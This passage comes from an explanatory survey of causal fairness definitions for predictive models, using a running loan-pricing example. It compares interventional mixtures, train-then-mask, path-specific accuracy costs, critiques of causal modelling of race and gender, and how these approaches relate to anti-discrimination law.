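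CDE_Y(x, x′ | a) ≠ CDE_R(x, x′ | a),

and at least one of the two values is more common or less common among people of race a than in the whole population.

In their loan example, officers charge b − X − A, and a bank that deletes race from the records ends up charging b − X − rP. The controlled direct effect of the postcode changes from zero to −r per unit, so the bank has induced discrimination via the postcode. The definition requires the original process to be fair, and these officers are unfair, but the comparison gives the same result with fair officers, who charge b − X and so also ignore the postcode. The definition does not require an arrow from race to postcode, so it also covers features that are associated with race only through a common cause. The 2017 definition of a proxy excludes such features.

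This leads to an objection to resolving variables. Grabowicz and colleagues argue that people can use a permitted path for redlining if nothing limits how much influence it carries. They include the 2017 paper among the work that does not focus on such a limit. In the savings example, the constraint let salary's total influence rise from 1.5 to 2, and all of that influence is permitted if salary is labelled as resolving.

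### Averaging over the attribute

The remedy that Grabowicz and colleagues propose is to fit a model with all the features, including the protected attribute, and remove the attribute afterwards. For each applicant, the bank calculates what the model would predict for every possible race and averages these predictions, using each race's share of the population as its weight:

R(x) = Σ P(A = a) · Ŷ(x, a),

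where Ŷ is the full model and the sum runs over all values of a. They call this a marginal interventional mixture. The bank needs race in its historical records but does not have to ask new applicants for it.

A flexible model trained without race also averages over race, but with different weights. It learns Σ P(A = a | X = x) · Ŷ(x, a), where the weights are each race's share among people with the same features as the applicant. If an applicant lives in a mostly non-white neighbourhood, the prediction is weighted towards the rate that officers charged non-white applicants. The mixture uses the same weights for everyone, so an applicant's features cannot serve as evidence of their race. In the loan example, the mixture gives b − X, the fair officers' formula.

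The same method can remove the postcode in the running example. The full model is X + P, and averaging over postcodes, whose mean is zero, leaves R = X, so salary keeps its weight of 1. But raising someone's postcode score by one unit still raises their salary, and therefore R, by 0.5, so the mixture fails Definition 3.

For features that are themselves unfairly influenced, Grabowicz and colleagues suggest two stages. The bank first corrects the salary by replacing the applicant's postcode with the average postcode in the salary equation, while keeping the applicant's own noise term, which gives X − 0.5P. The bank then puts the corrected salary into the full model and averages over postcodes as before, which gives R = X − 0.5P.

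The table compares these predictors. The effect of race is the total change in the score, along all paths, when A rises by one unit.

| Predictor | Formula | Effect of postcode | Effect of race | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | X + P | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Postcode left out | 1.57X | 0.79 | 2.36 | 0.86 |
| Mixture | X | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2017 constraint | 1.75(X − 0.5P) | 0 | 1.75 | 3.375 |
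| Two-stage mixture | X − 0.5P | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |

The 2017 constraint cancels the postcode's influence and then adjusts the remaining weights to reduce the error. The simple mixture keeps the original weights on permitted features and doesn't remove the postcode's influence on those features. As a result, the constrained predictor depends more on race overall than the simple mixture does, even though only the mixture discriminates through the postcode. The two-stage version cancels the postcode's influence and keeps the original weights on permitted features, but it has the largest error.

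Averaging also avoids the choice of a baseline race that Chiappa and Gillam's correction requires. In the example where their formula was M + L − 2A, the two-stage mixture automatically includes the constant of 1.5 that minimises squared error.

### Accuracy on fair labels

The errors in the table measure how closely each model agrees with officers who discriminated. In *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, Grabowicz and colleagues argue that a fair method should do well on fair labels after training on unfair ones. They call its error on the fair labels the cross-loss. In the loan example, with race and postcode scaled to variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6 between them, the cross-loss is 1 for a model that keeps race, 0.36 for one that leaves race out, and 0 for the mixture.

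The definition of a fair label in the running example is debatable. Fair officers might have scored people by their salary, X, or by the part of it that does not come from the neighbourhood, X − 0.5P. The table gives the mean squared error of each predictor on all three sets of labels.

| Predictor | Officers' labels, X + P | Fair labels, X | Fair labels, X − 0.5P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
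| Postcode left out | 0.86 | 1.14 | 2.79 |
| Mixture | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2017 constraint | 3.375 | 0.875 | 1.125 |
| Two-stage mixture | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Measured against either set of fair labels, the unconstrained predictor is the least accurate, and the predictor that leaves out the postcode is the second least accurate. The predictor under the 2017 constraint is more accurate than those two, but its extra weight on salary makes it less accurate than both mixtures.

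Grabowicz and colleagues prove a general result for additive discrimination, which adds some amount h(a) to the label of everyone of race a. If the fair labels are f(x) plus noise, the mixture recovers f(x) up to a constant, given enough data and a model that can represent the officers' behaviour. In this version, the bank chooses the averaging weights to minimise the training error instead of using population shares. The proof does not cover officers whose treatment of other features depends on race, such as those who ignore savings only for non-white applicants.

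### Experiments with interventional mixtures

In the earlier paper, Grabowicz and colleagues compared their mixture with three established types of fairness method: reweighting the training data, fitting a classifier under a constraint such as demographic parity or equalized odds, and adjusting a trained classifier's predictions. All the methods used logistic regression.

In one simulation without discrimination, the outcome depended on a feature X₂, which had a correlation of 0.5 with the protected attribute, but not on another feature, X₁. As the researchers strengthened the correlation between X₁ and the attribute, the classifiers with fairness constraints relied more on X₁ to offset the association between X₂ and the attribute, which allowed them to make more use of X₂. A fairness constraint can therefore cause induced discrimination even when the labels are fair. The mixture did not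 use X₁ as an offset.

The same paper reports tests on three real datasets: COMPAS, German credit data and the Adult census data. To strengthen the racial bias in COMPAS, the researchers removed 500 records of African-Americans who had not reoffended. Most of the other methods produced smaller gaps between groups than the mixture. But they either used the protected attribute directly or changed the influence of at least one of the two features most correlated with it, and their accuracy was significantly lower. The mixture is designed to keep those influences constant, so the result on influence is stronger evidence that it works as intended than that the goal is the right one.

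The later paper simulates an employer who hires purely on work experience. The simulated women have less experience and longer hair on average. A method that must narrow the hiring gap without using gender can do so by rewarding long hair, which puts a short-haired woman at a disadvantage to an equally experienced woman with long hair. Grabowicz and colleagues measured each method's utility relative to a perfect model, which scores 1. The mixture scored 1.000 and a preference-based method 0.997. Methods that equalise error rates scored between 0.328 and 0.838, and one that limits differences in hiring rates scored 0.179.

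Cross-loss is hard to test on real data because fair labels are rarely available. Grabowicz and colleagues therefore used photographs of celebrities labelled by hair colour, where discrimination in the original labels is unlikely. They relabelled half of the blond men in the training set as not blond, then trained a neural network on 5,548 images. Without information about gender, the network used hair and face shape as proxies for it and did poorly on blond men. For the mixture, they drew coloured boxes on the training images to indicate gender. At test time they ran each image with both kinds of marking and averaged the predictions. This brought the cross-loss close to that of a network trained on the correct labels. An adjustment for equalized odds gave smaller gaps on two of the three disparity measures but had the highest cross-loss.

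The discrimination in this experiment was not additive, so the method can work beyond the case covered by the proof. However, the researchers had introduced the discrimination themselves and knew which attribute it depended on. On the unaltered COMPAS and German credit data, where nobody knows the fair labels, the mixture performed much like a model that leaves the attribute out.

### Train-then-mask

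Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, had proposed a similar method called train-then-mask. The bank trains a classifier on all the features, including race, and then makes every decision as if all applicants had the same race. Finally, it adds a constant to everyone's score, choosing the value that maximises accuracy on a separate set of records.

Ghili and colleagues' definition of fairness has two parts. People who differ only in the protected attribute must get the same score. Within each group, the classifier must also not reverse the unconstrained classifier's ranking of any two people, or give different scores to people it ranks equally. In the loan example, the unconstrained formula b − X − A gives two white applicants with equal salaries the same rate, wherever they live. Leaving out race gives b − X − rP, under which the applicant in the poorer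 neighbourhood pays a higher rate. Ghili and colleagues treat such changes within a group as a sign that a feature is standing in for race.

They prove that train-then-mask gives the most accurate classifier that satisfies this definition, provided that the unconstrained classifier is separable. A classifier is separable if all the other features can be combined into a single number without knowing the person's race, and if within each race a higher number always means a higher score (or always a lower one). Logistic regression is separable, but a model in which long employment helps young applicants and hurts old ones is not, because no single ranking would match the order within both groups. For separable models, the interventional mixture ranks people in the same order as train-then-mask, since both scores rise and fall with the same number.

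Ghili and colleagues also use their definition to argue against equalising rates between groups. In a small invented dataset, a college admits three of four applicants from a protected group and two of four from the other group. Yet it rejects a protected applicant with a test score of 1400 and admits an identically qualified applicant from the other group. The protected group has a higher admission rate only because its members have higher scores. Equalising the rates would increase the discrimination against them.

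The next table gives results for linear classifiers on three datasets. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the gap in percentage points between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. "Relabelling" is an older method that changes some training labels to make the groups' rates more equal.

| Method | Adult (sex) | German credit (age) | COMPAS (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 82.5%, 17.0 | 75%, 26 | 76.8%, 35 |
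| Attribute left out | 82.4%, 16.3 | 73%, 23 | 76.5%, 22 |
| Train-then-mask | 82.3%, 9.2 | 74%, 19 | 76.6%, 20 |
| Relabelling | 80.7%, 5.3 | 73%, 20 | 74.7%, 23 |
| Same answer for everyone | 75.6%, 0 | 67%, 0 | 50.9%, 0 |

Compared with leaving the attribute out, train-then-mask narrows the gap on all three datasets and changes accuracy by at most one percentage point. On the Adult data, most of the narrowing comes from a fall in men's rate of positive predictions, from 24.3% to 18.8%, while women's rate rises from 8.0% to 9.6%. A fourth comparison method, which learns fair representations of the data, gave everyone the same prediction.

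Leaving out the attribute reversed the order of 1.6% of same-group pairs on both the Adult and German data, and 0.5% on COMPAS. Train-then-mask reversed none, as the theorem guarantees for separable classifiers like these. Neural networks are not separable, and with them train-then-mask reversed between 5.8% and 26.4% of pairs, though still fewer than leaving out the attribute did.

The definition relies on the unconstrained classifier to rank people fairly within each group. This is a serious weakness when the officers used a proxy. In the running example, the officers scored people by X + P and never looked at race. A full model fitted to their decisions gives race a weight of zero, so masking race or averaging over it leaves the score X + P unchanged. The resulting model satisfies both parts of the definition but discriminates through the postcode as much as the officers did. Grabowicz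 and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove such indirect discrimination unless the analyst recognises it and corrects the affected features first.

### The accuracy cost of each path

A bank that removes several influences may want to know how much accuracy it loses by removing each one. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, define the excess loss of a path as the increase in prediction error when the bank removes the influence along it. The total excess loss is the sum of the losses from removing these influences one after another.

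A linear model similar to theirs shows how this works. Let A be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let W = A + N with N of variance 1, and let Y = A + W plus noise that nobody can predict. Race affects Y directly and through W. Removing the direct influence leaves the predictor W and adds 1 to the mean squared error. Removing the indirect influence as well leaves nothing to predict with and adds another 4. In the opposite order, removing the indirect influence adds 2 and removing the direct influence then adds 3. The total is 5 either way, but the cost of the direct path is 1 in one order and 3 in the other. (The paper's own formula for this kind of model includes only half of the term for the overlap between the paths.)

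Plečko and Bareinboim resolve this by averaging over all possible orders, which gives an increase in error of 2 for the direct path and 3 for the indirect one. This average is called a Shapley value, after a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. They then divide the reduction in the gap between groups by the increase in error. Each path contributes 2 to the gap in this example, so removing the direct influence narrows the gap by 1 per unit of added error, and removing the indirect influence narrows it by 0.67.

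The loss in accuracy depends on what the bank counts as removing an influence. Plečko and Bareinboim require the direct and indirect effects to each be zero. This rules out the predictor W − A, whose excess loss would be 4 instead of 5, because its two effects cancel but are not zero individually.

They also require the influence along each permitted path to stay the same as in the training labels, so that constraining one path does not amplify the influence along another. This addresses the objection that a resolving variable can excuse any amount of influence. In the savings example, this rule would keep salary's total influence at 1.5. The best predictor would then be E + X − A, which Chiappa and Gillam's correction also gives. Preventing induced discrimination doubles the error on the officers' labels compared with the best fit under the constraint alone.

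In three real datasets, most of the loss of accuracy came from removing indirect influence. On COMPAS, removing the indirect effect of race reduced the AUC by about 12% and the gap between groups by 5%. Removing the direct effect barely changed the AUC because that effect was already very small. Removing the remaining association between race and reoffending, which runs through age and gender, reduced the AUC by 6% and the gap by 3%. On a dataset of credit card customers, removing the indirect effect of gender reduced the AUC by 5% and the gap by 1.5%, and the other effects were close to zero. On US census data about government employees' salaries, removing the indirect effect of gender again reduced accuracy the most, but removing the direct effect narrowed the gap most for a given loss of accuracy.

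Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension from a causal point of view. Other researchers have found negligible trade-offs or argued that none need exist. They disagree partly because the latter studies often use equalized odds as their criterion, which a perfect predictor satisfies automatically. Removing a causal path rules out the perfect predictor whenever the outcome depends on that path. Labels also matter, because all of these losses in accuracy are measured against recorded outcomes, which may include discriminatory decisions.

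### Policies that everyone would want to change

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, avoid that difficulty by judging decisions by their results. They consider a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants. The value of admitting someone with features x is

u(x) = E[Y(1) | X = x] + λ · 1(x belongs to group a₁).

The first term is the applicant's probability of graduating if admitted. The second is a bonus of λ for members of an under-represented group. People can disagree about the size of λ, so a policy is called strongly Pareto dominated if some other policy is better for every non-negative λ. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that causal fairness constraints almost always lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies, in the technical sense that the exceptions form a negligible set among all possible populations.

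A small example shows what domination means. Suppose a college has 100 places and two groups of 100 applicants. In each group, half the applicants have an 80% chance of graduating and half have a 40% chance. A lottery satisfies most of the causal criteria in the paper. It admits about 50 students from each group, and about 60 of the 100 admitted graduate. If the college instead admitted the 60 strongest applicants from the under-represented group and the 40 strongest from the other, it would expect 76 graduates and have a more diverse class.

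In general, a policy that cannot be improved in this way ranks the applicants within each group by their probability of graduating and admits everyone above a cut-off, which can differ between groups. With two groups, the college has two cut-offs to choose, and once it sets one, filling the available places fixes the other. Such a policy will therefore almost never exactly satisfy a fairness criterion that imposes two more equations. To satisfy the criterion, the college has to reject some applicants in favour of others from the same group who are less likely to graduate.

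The theorem covers three criteria. Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates across groups, both among applicants who would graduate if admitted and among those who would not. Conditional principal fairness requires equal rates among applicants who have the same outcomes whether admitted or rejected and who share certain other features. Path-specific fairness requires admission rates to stay the same if race changes along chosen paths, and it includes counterfactual fairness as a special case.

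Under one prominent definition, the college even has to admit everyone with the same probability. Counterfactual fairness shows how a criterion can have this effect. In the paper's version, an applicant's chance of admission must equal the average chance of the people they might have been if their race were different. For the applicants with the highest chance, that average can equal the maximum only if all of their possible counterparts have the same chance. The same is then true of the counterparts' counterparts, and if these chains eventually reach everybody, all applicants have the same chance. The argument requires uncertainty about what each person's counterpart would be like. The linear lending model has no such uncertainty because it determines each counterpart exactly, and a bank can satisfy counterfactual fairness by using the noise terms.

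The theorem does not cover the 2017 criterion for proxy discrimination, but the same reasoning can apply to it. When two white applicants have equal salaries, the constrained bank gives the one from the poorer neighbourhood a higher score. If people in better neighbourhoods are more likely to repay at a given salary, the bank could lend to the applicant from the better neighbourhood instead and lose less money without changing the racial composition of its borrowers. If repayment depends only on X − 0.5P, the bank cannot make this improvement.

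Defenders of causal constraints can reply that the theorem's "everyone" includes only people who care solely about graduation and diversity. Somebody who believes that a person's postcode should not affect their loan also cares about how the bank reaches its decisions, which u(x) leaves out. This position is coherent, but its holders have to accept that the principle can reduce the number of places for the group they want to protect.

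An institution may also be unable to use the better policy. That policy usually applies different cut-offs to different groups, which requires using race directly. An institution that is not allowed to do this can only compare policies that ignore race. The better policy also requires reliable estimates of who would graduate or repay. The bank in the running example has only the officers' scores, so swapping applicants to improve on those scores would bring back the officers' preference for good neighbourhoods.

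The theorem shows that a better policy exists, but not that anyone would adopt it. A college with λ = 0 has no reason to choose the policy with 60 students from the under-represented group, because taking 50 from each group would produce 80 graduates instead of 76. A regulator that cannot dictate the college's values might still prefer a constraint it can enforce.

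## Who decides the graph and the labels, and what if they are wrong?

Anyone who applies the 2017 method has to supply the causal graph, its coefficients, and the resolving and proxy labels, because the data do not contain them. The graph and coefficients are claims about how the world works, and they can be mistaken. The labels are moral judgements, so people who agree about the graph can still disagree about the labels.

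In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) give a hypothetical example in which the verdict depends on how one variable is labelled. A bank grants every small loan, but grants a large loan only if the applicant has a high salary. All men have high salaries and all women have low ones. The bank refuses a woman who asks for a large loan, but would have approved her if she were a man. The bank discriminates if salary has no label, but not if salary is labelled as resolving, because gender affects the decision only through salary.

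Whether Berkeley counts as discriminating likewise depends on how department choice is labelled. The definitions allow it to be labelled a proxy, since it is a descendant of gender. The university would then fail Definition 3 because some departments admit a larger share of their applicants than others, even if every department ignored gender.

Under Definition 1, an extra resolving label can only help a predictor, because it blocks more paths, but under tests that compare outcomes it can hurt. Suppose the bank now approves anyone who has either a high salary or low impulsivity, and that all women are low in impulsivity and all men high. Everyone gets a loan, so gender makes no difference. If a regulator then excuses salary, Chockler and Halpern's test holds a woman's salary at its low value while changing her gender to male. She would then have a low salary and high impulsivity, and the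 bank would refuse her, so the system fails a test it passed before salary was excused.

In Chockler and Halpern's scheme, the bank argues for the variables it wants to use, and the regulator then decides on the labels. They expect hard cases. For example, a state government might prefer budget analysts from prestigious universities because such people have done best in the past, but this preference puts African-American applicants at a disadvantage. They would want a strong argument before excusing the use of university rank.

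A regulator also has to check what a labelled variable contains. In another of their examples, a bank gets permission to use salary and to convert foreign salaries into its own units. During the conversion it replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women, so 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The bank can now base its decisions entirely on gender while using only a permitted variable.

### Proxies that do not descend from the protected attribute

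The 2017 definitions require a proxy to be a descendant of A. Chockler and Halpern object that a variable can also reveal A because the two share a cause. Let F be the religion of an applicant's parents, A the applicant's own religion, and P the kind of primary school the parents chose. Each is +1 for one religion and −1 for another, and half of the parents belong to each. A and P each match F with probability 0.9, independently of one another, and the bank lends only to people with P = +1. The graph is

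A ← F → P → R.

A and P agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Because the two religions are equally common, the bank approves 82% of applicants from the first and 18% of those from the second. But no directed path leads from A to R, so there is no unresolved discrimination. There is no potential proxy discrimination either, because the school is not a descendant of A and so cannot be labeled a proxy. Changing the school changes the decision, so the bank would violate the equation in Definition 3 if the rule about which variables can be proxies allowed the equation to be applied to the school.

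Chockler and Halpern propose treating every ancestor of a sensitive variable as sensitive too. The parents' religion then becomes sensitive, and F → P → R is a forbidden path. This works less well for race. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that the race of a person's parents is correlated with the same family circumstances one generation back, so the analyst faces the same problem.

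If the bank draws the graph, it may also leave out causes. Suppose its software infers from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion influences which holidays people celebrate, but in the bank's model the holidays are an input with no causes. The bank may not even know that the software uses them.

Here Chockler and Halpern turn to a statistical check. The regulator groups applicants by the inputs that are not permitted and looks for any sufficiently large group whose religious or gender composition differs from everyone else's by more than a set threshold. The regulator then repeats this among people with the same values of the permitted variables, because inputs can reveal more in combination. For example, pet ownership might be equally common among men and women but go with high salaries only among men, so pets and salary together would reveal more about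 gender than salary alone. The check would catch the bank that looks at schools, but it might miss a subtler pattern if the bank has better software than the regulator, as Chockler and Halpern worry.

### A hidden cause and the wrong coefficient

An unmeasured shared cause also distorts the constraint itself. In the worked example, the equations were P = A + N_P and X = A + 0.5P + N_X, and the officers' score was X + P. The bank found the coefficient β = 0.5 by regressing salary on postcode and race. Now suppose family wealth, which is not in the records, affects both postcode and salary, so that N_P and N_X have correlation ρ.

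The regression now gives a coefficient of 0.5 + ρ on the postcode, because part of the effect of wealth ends up there. The bank subtracts too much, and the best fit under its mistaken constraint is

R = (1.75 + ρ/2)(X − (0.5 + ρ)P).

This score changes by −ρ(1.75 + ρ/2) when we raise an applicant's postcode score by one unit. The last column of the table shows what the change would have been if the bank had left the postcode out.

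| Correlation ρ | Estimated β | Change under do(P), constrained | Change under do(P), postcode left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.18 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.57 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.00 | 0.81 |

When ρ is above about 0.41, the constrained predictor discriminates through the postcode more than the one that leaves it out, though in the opposite direction.

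The bank cannot calculate ρ from its records. The data for ρ = 0.3 would look exactly the same if there were no hidden wealth, the true β were 0.8 and the direct effect of race on salary were 0.7 instead of 1. If race affects salary only through the neighbourhood, however, the bank could use race as an instrument and calculate β by dividing the effect of race on salary by its effect on postcode.

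The bank can work out how large ρ would have to be before the predictor became unacceptable, then ask an expert whether family wealth could plausibly have that much influence. This is a sensitivity analysis, an idea statisticians have used at least since Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

In his thesis, Kilbertus develops a way to test how sensitive counterfactual fairness is to hidden confounding, based on work with four co-authors. The analyst starts with Model A, which has no hidden confounding, estimates each person's noise terms and trains a predictor on those alone. Model B has the same arrows, but its noise terms are correlated. The analyst fits Model B to the same data and uses it to generate the features each person would have had if their race were different. Estimating the noise terms from these new features with Model A would give the same terms and the same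 prediction if Model A were true, but generally gives different ones if Model B is true. The average squared difference between the two predictions measures the unfairness.

Kilbertus tried this on records of US law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades and admission test scores. Unfairness rose noticeably as the correlation moved away from zero, stayed roughly level between 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. A little confounding therefore increased unfairness nearly as much as a lot of it. Negative correlations increased unfairness less.

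Two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that didn't, came out as more unfair than the counterfactually fair one at every correlation. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kilbertus measured how far the ordinary predictors' predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much they would change if someone's race were different.

With more than two features, the worst case is harder to find. If one noise term has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two cannot be uncorrelated with each other, so the analyst can't just set every permitted correlation to its maximum. Kilbertus and colleagues use an optimisation algorithm to search for the worst combination. The results had a similar pattern on a survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, where the task was to predict health from three measures of satisfaction at work. Both versions of the method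 assume that the arrows between the observed variables are correct.

### Fitting against several graphs at once

Experts may disagree about the arrows too. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues imagine a university that wants to predict which students will graduate on time. One expert might think race affects hours of study only through students' need for a job, while another might think race also affects hours of study directly. Russell and colleagues propose training one predictor to be approximately fair under every candidate model.

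Requiring exact fairness under all of them is usually too strict. Suppose one economist tells the bank that β is 0.5 and another says it is 0.8. The first constraint is λ_P = −0.5λ_X and the second is λ_P = −0.8λ_X. Both hold only if the two weights are zero, in which case everyone gets the same score.

Russell and colleagues therefore allow the prediction to change by at most a small amount ε when the protected attribute changes. If a model leaves uncertainty about what a person would have been like, the change must stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Training adds a penalty for each candidate model under which the change exceeds ε. The bank could apply the same tolerance to the postcode and use the score 1.8(X − 0.65P). A one-unit increase in the postcode score then lowers this score by 0.27 if the first economist is right, and raises it by 0.27 if the second is.

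The method protects the bank only against the models on its list. Russell and colleagues also suggest using it for moral disagreements, but there it does not treat the two sides equally. In their example, a strict meritocrat thinks that nobody should adjust a student's hours of study for race, so the meritocrat gets a separate model in which race does not change those hours. In a linear model with exact constraints, the meritocrat requires all the other influences of race to add up to zero. An opponent who excuses nothing requires all the influences, including the one through study, to add up to zero. Both can be satisfied only if the influence through study is itself zero, so the method rules out the influence that the meritocrat would allow. Averaging over graphs makes sense when one of them is true and nobody knows which, but a label expresses a moral judgment and is not true or false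 in that way.

### Who is in the data

The way people came to be in the dataset can also introduce error. The causal models in this literature usually assume that the noise terms are independent and that the protected attribute shares no causes with other variables. Fawkes and colleagues show that these assumptions imply ignorability, which researchers normally expect only in a randomised trial. In data on law school applicants, ignorability for sex means that if the men who applied had been born female, they would as a group have looked just like the women who applied.

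This is hard to believe if society discourages some women from applying, because some of those men would not have applied had they been women. The assumption can also produce unfair predictions. Suppose a disability halves the time someone can study each day. A person who still gets good enough grades to apply to law school is probably exceptional, but the model would predict that they would be an average applicant without the disability.

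Fawkes and colleagues prove that the ignorability assumption fails for the Adult census data, which researchers have used to test several path-specific methods. The dataset includes every census respondent who meets certain rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning over $100 a year. A woman's overall chance of inclusion is about 0.48 times a man's. If ignorability held, a woman with any given features would have about 0.48 times the chance of inclusion that she would have had as a man. Since no chance is greater than 1, hers could be at most about 0.48, but a woman who meets the rules is certain to be included.

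So no causal model of the usual kind can give the right counterfactuals for sex on this dataset, whatever arrows it contains. The experiments that removed path-specific effects of sex from the Adult data therefore had no guarantee that those effects could be determined from the data. Fawkes and colleagues also prove that a predictor that is counterfactually fair under such a model satisfies demographic parity on the dataset, and they argue that in many settings this is all it achieves.

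Their proof assumes that sex at birth is close to random in the whole population. They leave race out because families of different races differ in wealth, education and neighbourhood before a child is born, so comparing race to a randomised trial is far-fetched.

The 2017 constraint doesn't use individual counterfactuals, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly, but selection can still bias the estimate of β. Suppose the bank has salary records only for borrowers, and the officers lent to applicants whose X + P was above a cut-off. Applicants from poor neighbourhoods are then in the records only if they had high salaries. A regression on these records underestimates the effect of neighbourhood on salary, even if it includes race and there is no hidden wealth.

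### Are race and gender separate from their effects?

All of these corrections assume that a causal graph can represent race or gender as a cause separate from its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Kohler-Hausmann had already argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that the counterfactual model of discrimination is wrong.

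Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticize modularity, the assumption that one can change any one mechanism in a causal graph and leave the others as they were. Path-specific effects and interventions both depend on it. They illustrate the difficulty with religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. By modularity, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects. But these practices and beliefs are part of what constitutes Catholicism, much as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule without causing it.

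They say the same about gender at Berkeley. The graph has an arrow from gender to department choice, as if gender were separate from the pattern of men applying for mathematics. In their view, that pattern is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. If as many women as men applied for mathematics, gender would mean something different in that society. They doubt that we can learn whether the university discriminates in our society by asking how it would treat women in that one.

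Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support this with a thought experiment about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, because a childhood bully had them, is irrational and perhaps unkind. But we would not call it discrimination in the sense that concerns the law, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. We would call it discrimination if people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics and treated as unsuited to it. So acting on gender is discriminatory because of the same facts that a causal graph lists as effects of gender. They conclude that researchers should first draw diagrams of what constitutes a group, and then argue about which treatment of it is fair.

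They accept that individuals vary. A Catholic can skip Mass, and an employer can learn that a particular Catholic does. But they object to treating such cases as evidence about what "Catholic" does on its own. This leaves open how much assuming modularity distorts the answer to a narrow question, such as whether one applicant's score would change if one fact about them were different.

Causal models can use fairly loose concepts, such as "smoker" or "the health of institutions", as long as people agree well enough on what they refer to. Kilbertus acknowledges in his thesis that the stability of this agreement is a serious concern for race and gender.

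### How far intervening on a proxy helps

Kilbertus and colleagues have a partial reply, since Definition 3 involves changing a name or a postcode, never a person's race. Weinberger (2023) gives the most useful defence of such interventions in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. He argues that experiments with names on job applications work because recruiters treat the name as a signal of race. The researchers change the signal, so nobody has to imagine an applicant who had lived a different life. Weinberger thinks this is compatible with the view that race is a social construction.

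In a causal graph, intervening on the name cuts the arrow from race to name, so the name should no longer carry information about race. Recruiters still react to it because they don't know about the intervention. A trained predictor behaves similarly because its weights come from past data in which names and race were associated, and editing the name on a test application doesn't change those weights.

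In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that a name conveys more than race. Studies have found that names typical of Black Americans also lead people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. A researcher who tries to hold those beliefs fixed must assume either that they are not part of perceiving someone's race, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find implausible, or that acting on them is not discriminatory, which is a moral claim. They think researchers can still test for discrimination but have to state and defend such assumptions.

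This objection barely weakens Definition 3 as a test, because a predictor fails if its scores depend on the name, whether the name suggests race, class or anything else. The objection matters when someone wants to call the result racial discrimination, and Kilbertus and colleagues already leave that judgment to the person who labels the name a proxy.

The reply is weaker for postcodes. Weinberger sets aside redlining and other discrimination through indirect proxies as more complicated. Taken literally, do(P = p) puts everybody in the same kind of neighbourhood, which would end residential segregation. If segregation is part of what race means, salaries after the intervention might not follow the equations the bank estimated. It is safer to read the intervention as moving a single applicant while society stays as it is.

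The method also assumes an arrow out of race, because a proxy has to be a descendant of A. Kilbertus and colleagues could drop this requirement and let people label as a proxy any variable that is associated with race and that they think should not count. Definition 3 would still make sense, and it would then also cover the religious school.

The bank also needs a record of race to estimate β. The regression uses only the recorded category, so race does not have to be a cause of anything. But if race is a bundle of family history, treatment by others and place, one column in a database will not fully capture it. Whatever the column misses can still affect both postcode and salary, and it distorts β in the same way that hidden family wealth does.

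## How do the definitions compare with the law and with the tests used today?

A bank that charges non-white applicants more because of their race breaks the law in both the United States, where this is called disparate treatment, and the European Union, where it is called direct discrimination. A bank that sets its rates by postcode without looking at race usually falls under a different rule, which covers practices that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage. This is called disparate impact in the US and indirect discrimination in the EU. The bank may defend such a practice by showing that it is a business necessity (in the US) or a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim (in the EU).

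The two legal systems treat proxies differently. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* explains that disparate treatment requires either intent or an explicit classification by the protected attribute. Most scholars have therefore assumed that an American bank avoids it by leaving race out of the model, unless someone picked the other inputs to harm a group. Direct discrimination requires no intent, so it can also cover a bank that uses a proxy unknowingly.

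### Is a resolving variable a business justification?

Labelling a variable as resolving is roughly equivalent to accepting a business justification, such as an employer's need for language skills that depend on country of origin. But the label permits any amount of influence from the protected attribute through that variable, while a court looks at the particular practice. For example, an employer who shows that a job requires basic German has not justified a test of literary German.

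A legal justification also depends on whether the practice is useful, which is not part of the definition of a resolving variable. Tschantz reports that the business necessity standard has weakened and now covers almost anything that furthers a company's goals. Several legal scholars expect most machine learning models to meet this standard, because a model trained to predict repayment, for example, relies on features that help predict it. A bank could then defend using postcodes even if everyone agreed to label the postcode a proxy. Westreich and Grimmelmann, whom Tschantz also discusses, want a stricter standard that would require an employer to explain why its model is not just using some features as a stand-in for race.

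In EU law, the fact that a protected trait helps to predict an outcome generally does not excuse direct discrimination. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the Court of Justice ruled against using gender to set insurance premiums, although gender helps to predict claims. The 2017 definitions set no such limit. Pregnancy is a descendant of sex, so people could label it resolving under Definition 1, which would excuse an employer who turns away pregnant applicants. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that a decision based on pregnancy is sex discrimination.

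### When using a proxy is direct discrimination

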